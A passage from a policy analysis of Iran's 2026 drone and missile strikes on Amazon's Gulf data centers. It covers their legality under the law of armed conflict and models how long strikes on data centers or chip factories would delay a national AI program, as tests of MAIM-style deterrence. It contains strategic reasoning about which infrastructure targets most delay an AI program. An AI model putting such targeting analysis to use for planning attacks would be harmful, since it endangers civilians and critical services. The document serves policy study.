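Reports also differ on where in the Emirates the two sites are. 404 Media put the strikes in Dubai, as did an internal Amazon message quoted in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) puts a damaged site in Abu Dhabi. Amazon's public statements identify the sites only by code. Both could be right, because there were two sites and Amazon's staff often name a whole region after a nearby airport. At least one of the two is probably in Abu Dhabi, since the Journal's account is later and more specific.

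The later damage was worst in Bahrain. Late in March, Amazon said the war had disrupted its Bahrain operations for the second time in a month. About a week later, Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. The ministry didn't name the company, but the Financial Times reported that it was Amazon, according to Yahoo! Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. The day before the ministry's announcement, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that had claimed the March strikes, had threatened American technology companies by name. The April damage took all of Amazon's Bahrain operations offline, according to Markovic's (2026) *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

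A truce held for part of the spring, and fighting resumed in July. On July 21, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence, and Amazon and the American and Bahraini governments did not comment. Amazon's status page had already listed Bahrain as unavailable for months. Amazon later said the damage in Bahrain covered several groups of data centers, but this doesn't confirm the claim, because the strikes of March and April would explain it. Morales's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reports that Amazon had stopped using the site Iran claimed to have hit in early April.

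The Briefs newsletter *Iran Hits AI Data Centers In The Gulf As Investment Decisions Slow* (2026) also lists an Oracle site in Dubai among the data centers hit, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for Amazon's sites.

### Damage and repair

Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires. People in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and food delivery apps. Insurance Journal's *Amazon's AWS Reports Outage After UAE Data Center Struck by 'Objects'* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, although the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption and didn't mention Amazon.

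Cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, and careful customers keep copies in more than one zone. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or flood should disable only one, but that distance gives little protection against an attacker who can send a drone to each. Iran disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once (Abuwasel, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, 2026). Amazon told customers that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

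Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew longer. It first expected to restore connections within hours, then said recovery would take at least a day. By early April, it was telling staff that two zones would be unavailable "for an extended period". On April 30, it told the public that repairs would take several months. By then it had suspended billing in the region and was urging customers to move whatever they could still reach and restore the rest from backups elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

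In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, the damaged sites were still mostly offline. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still repairing the other two Emirati zones and the equipment that all three share. Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will 'take several months'* identifies the two Emirati zones that took direct hits. One is the zone with the unrecoverable data, and the other was still under repair. The third zone also needed repairs, even though no drone is reported to have struck it.

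Amazon said most customers had already set up again in other regions, according to a statement quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Only customers with no copy outside the affected areas lost data permanently. Amazon is replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The length of the outage is a poor measure of how long a data center takes to repair, because Amazon had good reasons to wait. In April it had told its employees to give both regions a low priority. Its customers could go elsewhere, the fighting started again in July, and few companies would rush to install new servers in a building that might be hit again. A government that considered a data center vital to its survival might not wait.

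### Effects on investment

The Gulf states had planned to become a major center for AI. According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates had committed about $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, and their announced projects totaled 8 to 10 gigawatts. CSIS reports that Gulf officials, who had seen the alliance with Washington as protection, now ask whether it made them a target.

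The clearest sign of damage to these plans is OpenAI's delay in leasing space at the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Emirati and American officials had announced OpenAI as the first tenant, eventually taking 20% of the capacity, or about one gigawatt. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI didn't comment. The war is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI could also have other reasons to delay a commitment of that size, including its own finances.

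Pure DC, a data center developer, paused some investment decisions, according to Briefs. Most other companies said they were carrying on. G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi project, told The Next Web that its "conviction has only deepened". In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that Iran had meant to create hesitation and had failed. That conclusion now looks premature, since it came before the fighting resumed and before the report about the lease. The companies' statements are also weak evidence, because a company that needs foreign tenants would express confidence whatever it privately thought. The best evidence that Iran failed is that construction in Abu Dhabi has continued.

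Even if Iran scared investors away from the Gulf, it probably didn't reduce the world's supply of AI computing much. One fund manager told Semafor, in *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, that investors were more interested than expected in European data centers. Amazon's share price rose after the attacks. The company plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and can afford to lose a few buildings.

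### Military responses

On March 5, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the bombing as a response to the attacks on Amazon. It may have been, but both air forces had been bombing Tehran for days and might have hit those buildings anyway. On March 11, the Tasnim News Agency, which is close to the Iranian government, published a list of dozens of other sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centers, and labeled them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

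The Pentagon has done less to protect data centers than one might expect. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) lists several American measures, including a Pentagon AI strategy and a committee that will assess risks to AI infrastructure. But the strategy dates from January 2026 and Congress passed the law creating the committee in December 2025, so neither was a reaction to the war. A new cloud contract will spread military computing across more locations. Balents notes that the Pentagon has not yet extended Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, to AI data centers.

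### Iran's justification and the law of armed conflict

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this is an admission that the Guards had not established what the centers did before attacking them. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to do this before bombing a building. The Intercept (2026) reports that the motive was to highlight the sites' role, which makes more sense, and the difference may be due to translation. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also argued the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

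Militaries may have used the Gulf data centers, but Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any did. Amazon is one of four companies that supply cloud computing to the Pentagon under a large shared contract, but the United States generally requires contractors to keep its military data on American soil or bases unless they get special permission. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military that did use the Gulf sites was more likely running AI tools near the fighting, where delays matter, than storing files.

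The law treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. A data center becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This wording comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but the rule binds them as customary law.

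Whether a data center is a military objective usually depends on its current use and its purpose, meaning how its owner intends to use it later. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon doesn't make an Amazon data center a military objective if the work happens elsewhere. A site that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that only stores personnel files on park rangers would not. If in doubt, an attacker must presume the building is civilian.

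Many data centers serve soldiers and civilians on the same hardware. Hickey and colleagues explain that cloud companies often separate the two only by software, which doesn't limit what a bomb destroys. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

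Lawyers disagree about which harm to weigh against the military gain from a strike. The United States and Israel would count harm to people and other property, but not damage to civilian servers inside the data center. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count the servers too. Losing access to a bank account is generally an inconvenience that doesn't count, unless it leads to physical harm such as hunger. Deaths from a hospital shutdown do count if the attacker could have foreseen them. Backups reduce the military gain, because an attacker achieves little by destroying one of several copies.

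Moffet and Travers think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. They also argue that attacking a shared data center risks being indiscriminate even if a military does use it, because a missile can't hit only the military's servers. Klonowska and Schmitt don't give a final verdict without knowing what Iran knew, but they say the strikes were illegal if the sites had no present or planned military use. By that test, the strikes look illegal on the public evidence. Iran said the July attack was retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. But the treaty also bans reprisals against civilian objects, as another article in Just Security notes, so the site Iran attacked would still have to be a military objective.

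A frontier training site would raise different problems. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, about Amazon's data center in Indiana, the second-largest on Epoch AI's list. Anthropic used the site to help build its model Claude, which the American military reportedly used to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos said that past training would not make the site a target, but that it could become one if it were currently training a model in use for military operations. That standard might cover some of the projects that alarm a rival. A rival would find it much harder to justify striking a commercial project on the grounds that it might someday produce a superintelligence, since the law excludes speculative military advantages.

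Proportionality, though, would be easier to satisfy at a remote site used only for training. But these rules govern how states fight once an armed conflict exists. A government that struck a rival's data center in peacetime would first have to show that it was entitled to use force. The UN Charter permits self-defense against an armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack.

### How much the strikes say about deterrence

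The Gulf strikes are good evidence that large data centers are vulnerable. Iran shut down much of a wealthy company's regional network while under heavy bombardment and soon after losing its leader, using drones that cost far less than the servers in the data centers. The strikes also suggest that redundancy may not protect a cloud service from a determined state.

The Gulf strikes are weaker evidence that a strike would stop an AI project. The Gulf sites ran ordinary cloud services, which can move to any region with spare capacity. A developer in the middle of a frontier training run might find no spare cluster large enough, and in that respect would suffer more than Amazon's customers did. But permanent data loss, which occurred in the Gulf, would be less of a problem for a careful developer, because a model's weights are easy to copy to another continent.

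The strikes are also weak evidence about whether a government would carry out a MAIM threat. Iran was already in an open war with the United States, so it had little reason to fear starting one. It hit American property in two small countries without nuclear weapons. A state enforcing MAIM would have to attack in peacetime, and its target might be in the home territory of a nuclear power. Even if the bombing of data centers in Tehran was retaliation in kind, it doesn't show how Washington would have reacted to the same attack in peacetime.

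Iran's purpose was also different. It was hurting its enemies' partners and, by its own account, their military support, which is closer to punishment than to the denial on which Hendrycks and his coauthors rely. Nobody has suggested that it was trying to keep Amazon from building a dangerous model. There is no sign that the loss of the data centers changed American policy. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* predicts that other states will follow Iran's example. That seems likely in wars between countries that are already bombing each other's power plants and ports, but a peacetime strike on a research project would be a much bigger step.

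Iran's threat against Stargate UAE is a closer parallel to MAIM, because it targeted a large AI data center still under construction, and Iran had just shown it could hit such buildings. It is an imperfect test, because the threat came with no demand to stop AI research. Construction went on, but Emirati officials turned to dispersing and burying data centers, and the main foreign tenant put off signing. If a rival reacted to MAIM in the same way, the threat would cause some delay but also encourage the hardening the proposal is supposed to prevent.

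## How soon would an AI program recover from strikes?

Wrecking a data center stops whatever was running inside it, but the owner can rebuild. MAIM depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "relative ease" of sabotaging a dangerous AI project, but ease isn't enough if the rival repairs the damage in a few months. MIRI says a key assumption behind any plan to stop AI by force is that a successful attack forestalls smarter-than-human AI rather than just interrupting work on it. Amazon's Gulf sites were still mostly offline after six months, but Amazon was in no hurry, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would try to rebuild faster.

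### Replacing one data center

A large surface site usually takes one to three and a half years to build, and much of that time goes on getting permits and waiting for a grid connection. A developer who skips the wait can build much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and had them running in 122 days, by its own count. It doubled the number in another 92 days. It avoided the wait for grid power by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. Meta has put some of its chips in large tents, also to save time. A program recovering from a strike might have to clear rubble first, which neither company did, but its government could also get its orders priority with suppliers.

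Most of the money would go on chips and the equipment around them. An advanced chip takes several months to make, and Nvidia's customers order well ahead, so a developer at the back of the queue would wait a long time. Two or three weeks of the world's AI chip production would be enough to refill even the largest site, Colossus 2, which holds very roughly 4% of the world's AI compute. This assumes that the world's stock doubles every ten months, or grows by about 7% a month. Other customers have already paid for those chips, but the Defense Production Act lets the US government order American companies to fill its orders first, so the developer might not have to wait its turn.

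Electricity is the more likely bottleneck. In 2025, American buyers were waiting two years or more for large transformers, and makers of large gas turbines had sold their output years ahead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, modeled the economics of data centers and concluded that "time to power" matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. The paper is about investment, but the same delay would hold up a developer who had replacement chips but no electricity to run them. The developer could take equipment from a site still under construction, which would delay that less urgent project instead.

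Much of an AI program would survive even if a strike completely destroyed its data center. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout a training run, so a developer that stored them elsewhere would lose only hours or days of training. The code is also stored elsewhere, and most of the researchers work in other cities. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, discusses agreements enforced by destroying a violator's compute. It considers a violator that copies out its weights and algorithmic insights just before the attack, which would give it a decisive lead in the race to rebuild. Forethought warns that taking even a few days to detect the violation or destroy the compute could be too slow. Even an immediate strike would leave the researchers with what they remember.

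A destroyed site would be out of action for a few months to three years, depending mostly on power equipment and political urgency. The developer might lose much less time, because the leading companies use several sites and could move their most important work to the others by giving paying customers less capacity. An attacker would have to target the country's compute as a whole to delay a project for long.

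### A worked example for a whole country

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a country has a stock of compute C, which doubles every T months as new chips arrive. A strike destroys a share f of the stock, but chip production continues and the country installs the new chips on the original schedule. After t months, its compute is

C × (2^(t/T) − f)

Without the strike, the stock would have been C × 2^(t/T). The country has permanently lost f × C, but that fixed loss matters less each month as the stock grows.

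The damage is easier to judge as time lost. Losing half its compute puts a country back where it was one doubling time ago. Losing three-quarters puts it back two doubling times, and losing 90% puts it back 3.3, so destroying the last few percent sets it back more than destroying the first few. But the lag shrinks if the country keeps adding compute as originally planned. After a 90% loss, it would be 0.86 doubling times behind its original schedule one doubling time later, and 0.37 behind after two.

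The seven-month doubling time for the largest single site is one guide to the current value of T. A country's whole stock may grow more slowly, so the table also shows a doubling time of ten months.

| Time since a strike that destroyed 90% | Months behind schedule if T = 7 | Months behind schedule if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 33 |
| One year | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Two years | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The first row agrees fairly well with a rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. But that rule describes a lasting advantage, and in this example the disadvantage is mostly gone within a year.

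The table counts only chips, but a developer also loses the work that the destroyed chips would have done. Suppose a training run starts on the day of the strike and would have taken three months on the country's entire stock. If T = 7 and the strike destroys 90% of the stock, the run takes nearly seven months, a delay of just under four, because most of the processing has to wait for new chips. That delay would be painful in a close race, but it is small for what would be the largest bombing campaign ever directed at an industry in peacetime.

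The example's most important assumption is that chip production continues. If production stopped on the day of the strike, the country would stay at a tenth of its former compute and fall one month further behind every month. The second most important is the doubling time. A country whose stock doubled every two years would still be 21 months behind after two years, because it would replace the lost chips slowly. The example also assumes that the country has sites with enough power for the new chips. Otherwise the chips would sit in warehouses, and recovery would depend on how quickly the country could build them. Finally, the example assumes that AI progress depends only on chips, ignoring better software.

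### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

In 2026, Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and national security, published a much more detailed model of how long the United States or China would take to reach superintelligence after losing various amounts of compute. Its main estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. For a strike in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario modeled.

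The model starts from a target, the amount of effective compute a developer needs to train a given kind of AI. Effective compute means processing adjusted for better software. If researchers discover how to train an equally good AI with half the processing, they double the effective compute of every chip they own. Choussat takes the targets for a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

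The model then projects how much compute each country will have, using a forecast by Romeo Dean for the world total and Epoch AI's data for each country's share and the sizes of its data centers. China's share starts at 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, on the expectation that the United States will close off some of the ways China obtains chips. Another component, also from the AI Futures Project, estimates software progress from compute, because researchers use chips to run experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that design them. A strike cuts the projected compute, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the target.

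Choussat groups the possible attacks by severity.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | The largest sites, holding 50% to 90% of the country's compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip production | The factories that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
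| Medium | Both at once | A peak delay not much longer, but the attack stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of all new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

Destroying data centers alone makes little difference, as in the worked example, because the country is about to install more compute than it has ever owned. The maximal scenario has a larger effect because it also limits new compute. Few factories are left to make chips, and the attacker destroys most of the chips they do make. This would require the attacker to bomb a nuclear power every month for years.

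Choussat gave more precise figures in a comment on a LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*. If an early strike cuts the leading lab's present and future compute by 90% and is accompanied by an attack on chip production, superintelligence is delayed by about seven and a half years in either country, well above the headline range of one to five years. The delay shrinks to six months as the strike gets closer to when training would have finished.

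### Why early strikes on chip factories delay more

Suppose a project needs eight times the country's present compute. If compute doubles every seven months, the project is 21 months from having enough, and seven-eighths of the chips it needs don't exist yet. An attacker who stops chip production for three years delays the project by about three years without striking a data center. If the project instead needs only 10% more compute than the country has, losing the factories would hardly matter, because the developer could run its existing chips 10% longer. Between these two cases, the factories' value as a target falls steadily as more of the needed chips reach data centers.

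The data centers become more important over the same period, but destroying them never has as large an effect as an early attack on production. A late attack that destroys the data centers but spares the factories disrupts the defender's program for a few months. Hitting both leaves the defender with a small stock and no quick way to enlarge it, so the medium scenario keeps its effect for longer.

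Chip production is far more concentrated than computing. By Choussat's count, fewer than about ten factories make the most advanced chips or package them with their memory. Losing them would remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if every other supplier were undamaged. Most of these factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose Chinese counterpart is SMIC. Production is also hard to restart. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD findings that a chip can require more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals, and that a shortage of one input can halt production far downstream. TSMC broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. It could draw on its experienced engineers in Taiwan, but a country rebuilding after an attack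 on Taiwan might not have their help.

Chip factories are poor targets for MAIM because they aren't AI projects. TSMC also makes the processors for most of the world's better phones and for many cars and medical devices. Nobody would see an attack on it as a limited response to a dangerous training run, and the attack would fall on a third party, Taiwan, which is already the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. On the escalation ladder, such an attack belongs with broader hostilities, on the fifth rung or above. China would also hurt itself, because it relies heavily on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, which TSMC makes.

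A strike on chip factories works best years before superintelligence, but that is when a government has the least evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time a rival has an obviously alarming model, it has probably installed most of the chips it needs.

Countries can also interrupt chip production without force. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which Choussat co-wrote for AI Frontiers (2026), calls the chip supply chain the most fragile and specialized industry in the world, and says that the United States and China could each slow the other through export controls or by sabotaging key suppliers. The United States already uses export controls against China. These reduce a rival's future chip supply, much as destroying a factory would, but with a far smaller risk of war. Smuggling makes them less effective.

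### How many sites an attacker would have to destroy

Choussat expects a serious attack to involve several dozen targets, counting data centers and chip factories, and calls this estimate conservative. The attacker needs to hit that many because it has to destroy most of a country's compute at once. Destroying half sets the country back only by the time its compute takes to double, so an attacker who wants a long delay has to hit more sites, including progressively smaller ones.

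Epoch AI's data suggest that several dozen is too low for the 90% cases. By its estimates, the 99 large data centers it tracks hold at most 79% of the world's AI compute, so destroying all of them would fall short of 90%. Some of the compute it hasn't located is probably at other large sites. The rest is at sites too small to notice from above, which an attacker would first have to find. China has fewer chips and perhaps fewer sites, but less is publicly known about where they are.

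An attacker could strike fewer sites by concentrating on those that one leading developer uses, which might be half a dozen. This would hurt the developer but leave most of the country's chips intact, and the government could give the developer some of them.

### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A country's AI companies normally compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take control of the surviving chips. Choussat models this by giving the leading company 90% of the remaining compute and of any added later, all for AI research and development. The company stops serving customers, which the model assumes would otherwise use 37% of its best chips at first and about 9% later.

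Government reallocation of the surviving compute could offset even a large strike. Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the country's compute and uses 63% of that for research, or 12.6% of the national total. (The 63% is what remains under the model's assumption about customers, while the fifth is only an example.) If a strike destroys 80% of the country's compute and the government gives the company 90% of the rest, the company has 18% of the original total for research, more than it had before. The attacker would have to destroy more than 86% of the country's compute to reduce the company's research capacity. If 90% were destroyed, the company would still have about 70% of that capacity.

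In the model, concentrating compute in the leading lab nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After the milder attacks, it can make that lab faster than it would have been without an attack, so the attacker has in effect forced an industrial policy on its rival. In Choussat's example, China blockades Taiwan to slow American AI, but the blockade alarms the US government into giving one lab more compute than it would otherwise have had.

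This surely overstates how well a seizure would go. The surviving chips would be of different makes and spread across dozens of buildings, which would hamper a single large training run more than an intelligence recursion. Seizing them would also end the AI services that businesses and hospitals rely on and that provide the companies' revenue. But a government that had just lost 80% of its data centers to enemy missiles would have emergency powers and a frightened public, so these objections might not delay it for long.

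A government could also concentrate its compute without being attacked, as MAIM's supporters might point out. But this makes the problem worse, because a state that takes superintelligence seriously and can concentrate its compute at any time has less reason to expect a strike to stop it. A state that has already concentrated its compute has less to gain from doing so after an attack, so how much of a strike's damage it can offset this way depends on how far it had gone before the strike.

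### Whether better software can replace lost chips

Missiles can't destroy algorithms, so a country with few chips can still reach its target if software progress is fast enough. This possibility caps every delay in Choussat's model. The LessWrong post on compute cuts suggests that software efficiency now improves perhaps tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost 90% of its chips could make up for the loss within a year without buying any more. At threefold a year, it would take about two years.

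Neither figure would hold after a strike, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The same post estimates how much longer a lab would take to get from one level of capability to another after losing chips. It divides the lab's research compute between experiments, AI systems that work as researchers, and training the final models, and assumes that each falls by a factor of ten.

Progress drops at first to a tenth of its former speed. It then recovers partway, because software continues to improve and each remaining chip does more. If r is the factor by which research effort falls, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the long-run slowdown N is

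N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

If ideas never got harder to find, b would be zero and the lab would slow down only by as much as its research effort did. If they got harder very quickly, N would approach ten, because better software could no longer make up for any of the missing chips. With realistic values for both, the post estimates a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and eight. Six months of research would then take about three years, with an 80% range of 21 months to four years.

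These figures compare a lab whose compute is frozen with one whose compute is cut to a tenth and then frozen. They therefore apply to the maximal scenario, or to an attack that also stops chip production, and would greatly exaggerate the effect of a single strike on data centers. According to a reply in the comments, the median would be closer to five if the cut came well before AI had automated programming.

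According to the post, several well-known models of AI progress, including the AI Futures Project's, also have a flaw. They multiply all the processing a lab has ever used by its current software efficiency. This works well enough while growth is smooth, but not after a strike. Cutting the accumulated total by 90% treats most of the lab's past training as lost, which overstates the damage. Leaving the total unchanged understates the damage, because each new algorithm is then counted as improving past training runs as well as future ones. Choussat uses the AI Futures Project's account of software progress, so his delays might be wrong for this reason, though whether they are too long or too short depends on how he applied the cut.

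Other researchers think software depends so closely on compute that it could hardly make up for lost chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Both this length and the compute used to train AI have grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so AI's abilities grow in proportion to compute. If the model is taken literally, a country whose compute stopped growing would stop making progress, and recovery could take much longer than the few years in Choussat's model. However, their model assumes there can be no intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the event MAIM is mainly meant to prevent.

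Which view is right depends partly on whether researchers can test a new algorithm on a small model and trust it to work on a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that rapid progress through software alone is less likely if the most important discoveries prove useful only at large scale. In that case, a country left with a tenth of its chips would have ideas it couldn't test. Nobody knows how quickly AI researchers would make discoveries either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software efficiency would double between 0.4 and 3.6 times, with a median of 1.2, for each doubling of the research put into it. Progress would speed up if that number is above one and slow down if it is below. Because the range extends well to both sides of one, it can't support a confident estimate of how long any strike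 would delay superintelligence.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost. Choussat admits that this is doubtful, because private investors and their insurers would hesitate to put billions of dollars into a building that a foreign air force had threatened to destroy. Some investors became more cautious in the Gulf after far smaller attacks. American AI depends mostly on private money, so if investors fled and the government did not replace their funding, the strike would delay the country much longer than the model predicts. In the worked example, T would lengthen, and recovery would slow when it mattered most. But a government that believed the race would decide its survival would probably find the money, since governments have financed more expensive things in wartime.

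Skilled workers are also scarce. In a working paper on AI and global security, Hoover Institution (2026) lists the constraints on American and Chinese AI, including a pool of elite engineers and data scientists that numbers in the hundreds and a limited supply of electricians and other skilled workers who build data centers. A strike at a remote site would kill or injure few of the researchers, who work elsewhere, but some might refuse to continue. Electricians might reasonably decline to work on a site that had already been hit. Repairing dozens of data centers at once would also take many more construction workers and electricians than repairing one, which is a reason to doubt that the fast builds of recent years would be repeated across a country.

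The model also leaves out war. After an attack on this scale, both countries would probably be fighting, and their armed forces would compete with their AI programs for power equipment, engineers and chips. The attacker might also lose its own data centers to a counterstrike. Choussat thinks this would happen to China and leave it further behind than before it attacked. War would lengthen the delays for both countries, but this wouldn't help the attacker if its own delay were as long as the defender's.

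Most of these omissions make the defender's recovery look too quick, so one to five years looks more like a central guess than an upper limit. They still don't support the idea of a lasting stalemate, because the defender would eventually recover even if it took much longer.

### How the model's assumptions compare with 2026 data

Dean's 2025 compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* had the world's AI compute growing about 2.25 times a year, or doubling roughly every ten months. The record for compute at a single site has since grown faster than that, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, matching the forecast rate. If the world total is growing closer to the faster rate, a defender would replace lost data centers sooner than the model suggests. Strikes on chip production would also do more damage, because a larger share of the compute a project needed would come from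 chips not yet made.

The model's figure for China looks too high. It comes from two estimates in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have*. Aqib Zakaria counted chips shipped, smuggled, made in China and rented from Western cloud companies, and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100s. A colleague got 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

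The two sources measure different things. Rented chips in other countries add to what Chinese developers can use, but a strike on China wouldn't affect them, and Washington could cut off many of them without using force. The lower figure may therefore be better for modeling missile strikes on Chinese soil. If China has 5% of the world's compute rather than the 9% projected in the model, it is a little less than one doubling behind the projection, or about six months at the faster rate of growth. That would hardly change how long a strike would delay China, but it would give the United States less reason to launch one.

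### Whether a few years would be worth having

Hendrycks and his coauthors don't need a strike to stop a rival forever. They hope states will hold back until they can verify each other's conduct, and a delay of a few years could allow a lot of negotiation. In a race where the leaders are months apart, a year's delay would also be enough to change who finishes first. A government that expects to lose its lead whenever it gets close to finishing has less to gain by racing, even if it could eventually succeed. This is the best reply to the objection that strikes only delay a program, and it shows that the length of a delay matters less than how it compares with the gap between the rivals.

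Developers could also use the time for technical work. The AI Frontiers article describes how, during a slowdown, they could, for example, make AI systems harder to trick into misbehaving, test them in isolation from the internet, and improve the tools for examining their inner workings. Governments would have longer to prepare for new weapons and unemployment. The article is about a slowdown that both countries have negotiated, with inspectors from each in the other's labs.

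Choussat argues that a delay won by bombing would be worse than one gained by other means. The defender would know it had an enemy willing to attack its territory. It would probably move its projects into protected sites under military control and look for AI capabilities that could remove the threat. It would be less inclined to spend the extra years on safety, or to be generous if it won. If the attacker used the time to demand inspections, it would be doing so under threat of force, and the defender would have strong reasons to cheat.

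*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its data centers keep growing, so that it reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would have had without the pause. A strike would have a similar effect. After two or three doubling times, the struck country's stock of chips would be nearly back on schedule, but its research would still be behind. It would then go through the most dangerous stage of AI development with more chips than it would have had without the attack, and could go through it faster. The extra chips could also support more safety research, but a country that had just been put in last place by an attack might not use them that way.

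The case for a strike is therefore strongest for a government that believes disaster is months away and has no better option. Even the six-month delay estimated in the model for a strike at the very end could matter a great deal, since in that time someone might discover a fault in the rival's AI or its leaders might agree to negotiate. But the government would have to get the timing right, because a strike after training had finished would leave the rival with a saved copy of a superintelligence and fewer chips to run it on.

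## How would a government know when to strike?

A government that waited until the last useful moment to strike would have to recognize that moment by watching another country's research from abroad. It needs little more than a hunch to start spying, because spying does little harm if it finds nothing alarming. Covert sabotage needs better grounds, but the government can stop if its suspicion proves wrong, and the victim may never learn that the damage was deliberate. A government cannot deny or undo a missile strike, and if the data center was only running ordinary services, such as a bank's website, the attacker has risked war over a public mistake.

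The more an attack would harm the attacker, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Let p be the probability that a rival's project is about to produce a dangerous superintelligence, L the loss if it does, q the chance that an attack would prevent that, and C the loss the attacker would suffer from attacking, whether or not the suspicion was right. Attacking makes sense only if p × q × L > C, or p > C/(qL). Suppose a missile strike has an even chance of working and C is a fifth of L. The government should then be more than 40% sure before striking. If covert sabotage is equally likely to work but C is only a hundredth of L, the threshold falls to 2%.

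Even good intelligence may not reach 40%, because harmless data centers greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose one of 100 large sites is dangerous, and an agency would recognize it 90% of the time but would also wrongly suspect 5% of the others. The agency would raise about five false alarms, so any site it suspects would have only a 15% chance of being the dangerous one. That would justify sabotage in this example but not a missile. If a second source, equally accurate and independent, pointed to the same site, the chance would rise to about 77%. In practice, two sources often share errors, for instance because both start from the same record of chip purchases.

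Leaders who feared a greater loss would also need less evidence to strike. If they thought the loss would be ten times worse, their threshold would fall to 4%.

### The intelligence recursion as a red line

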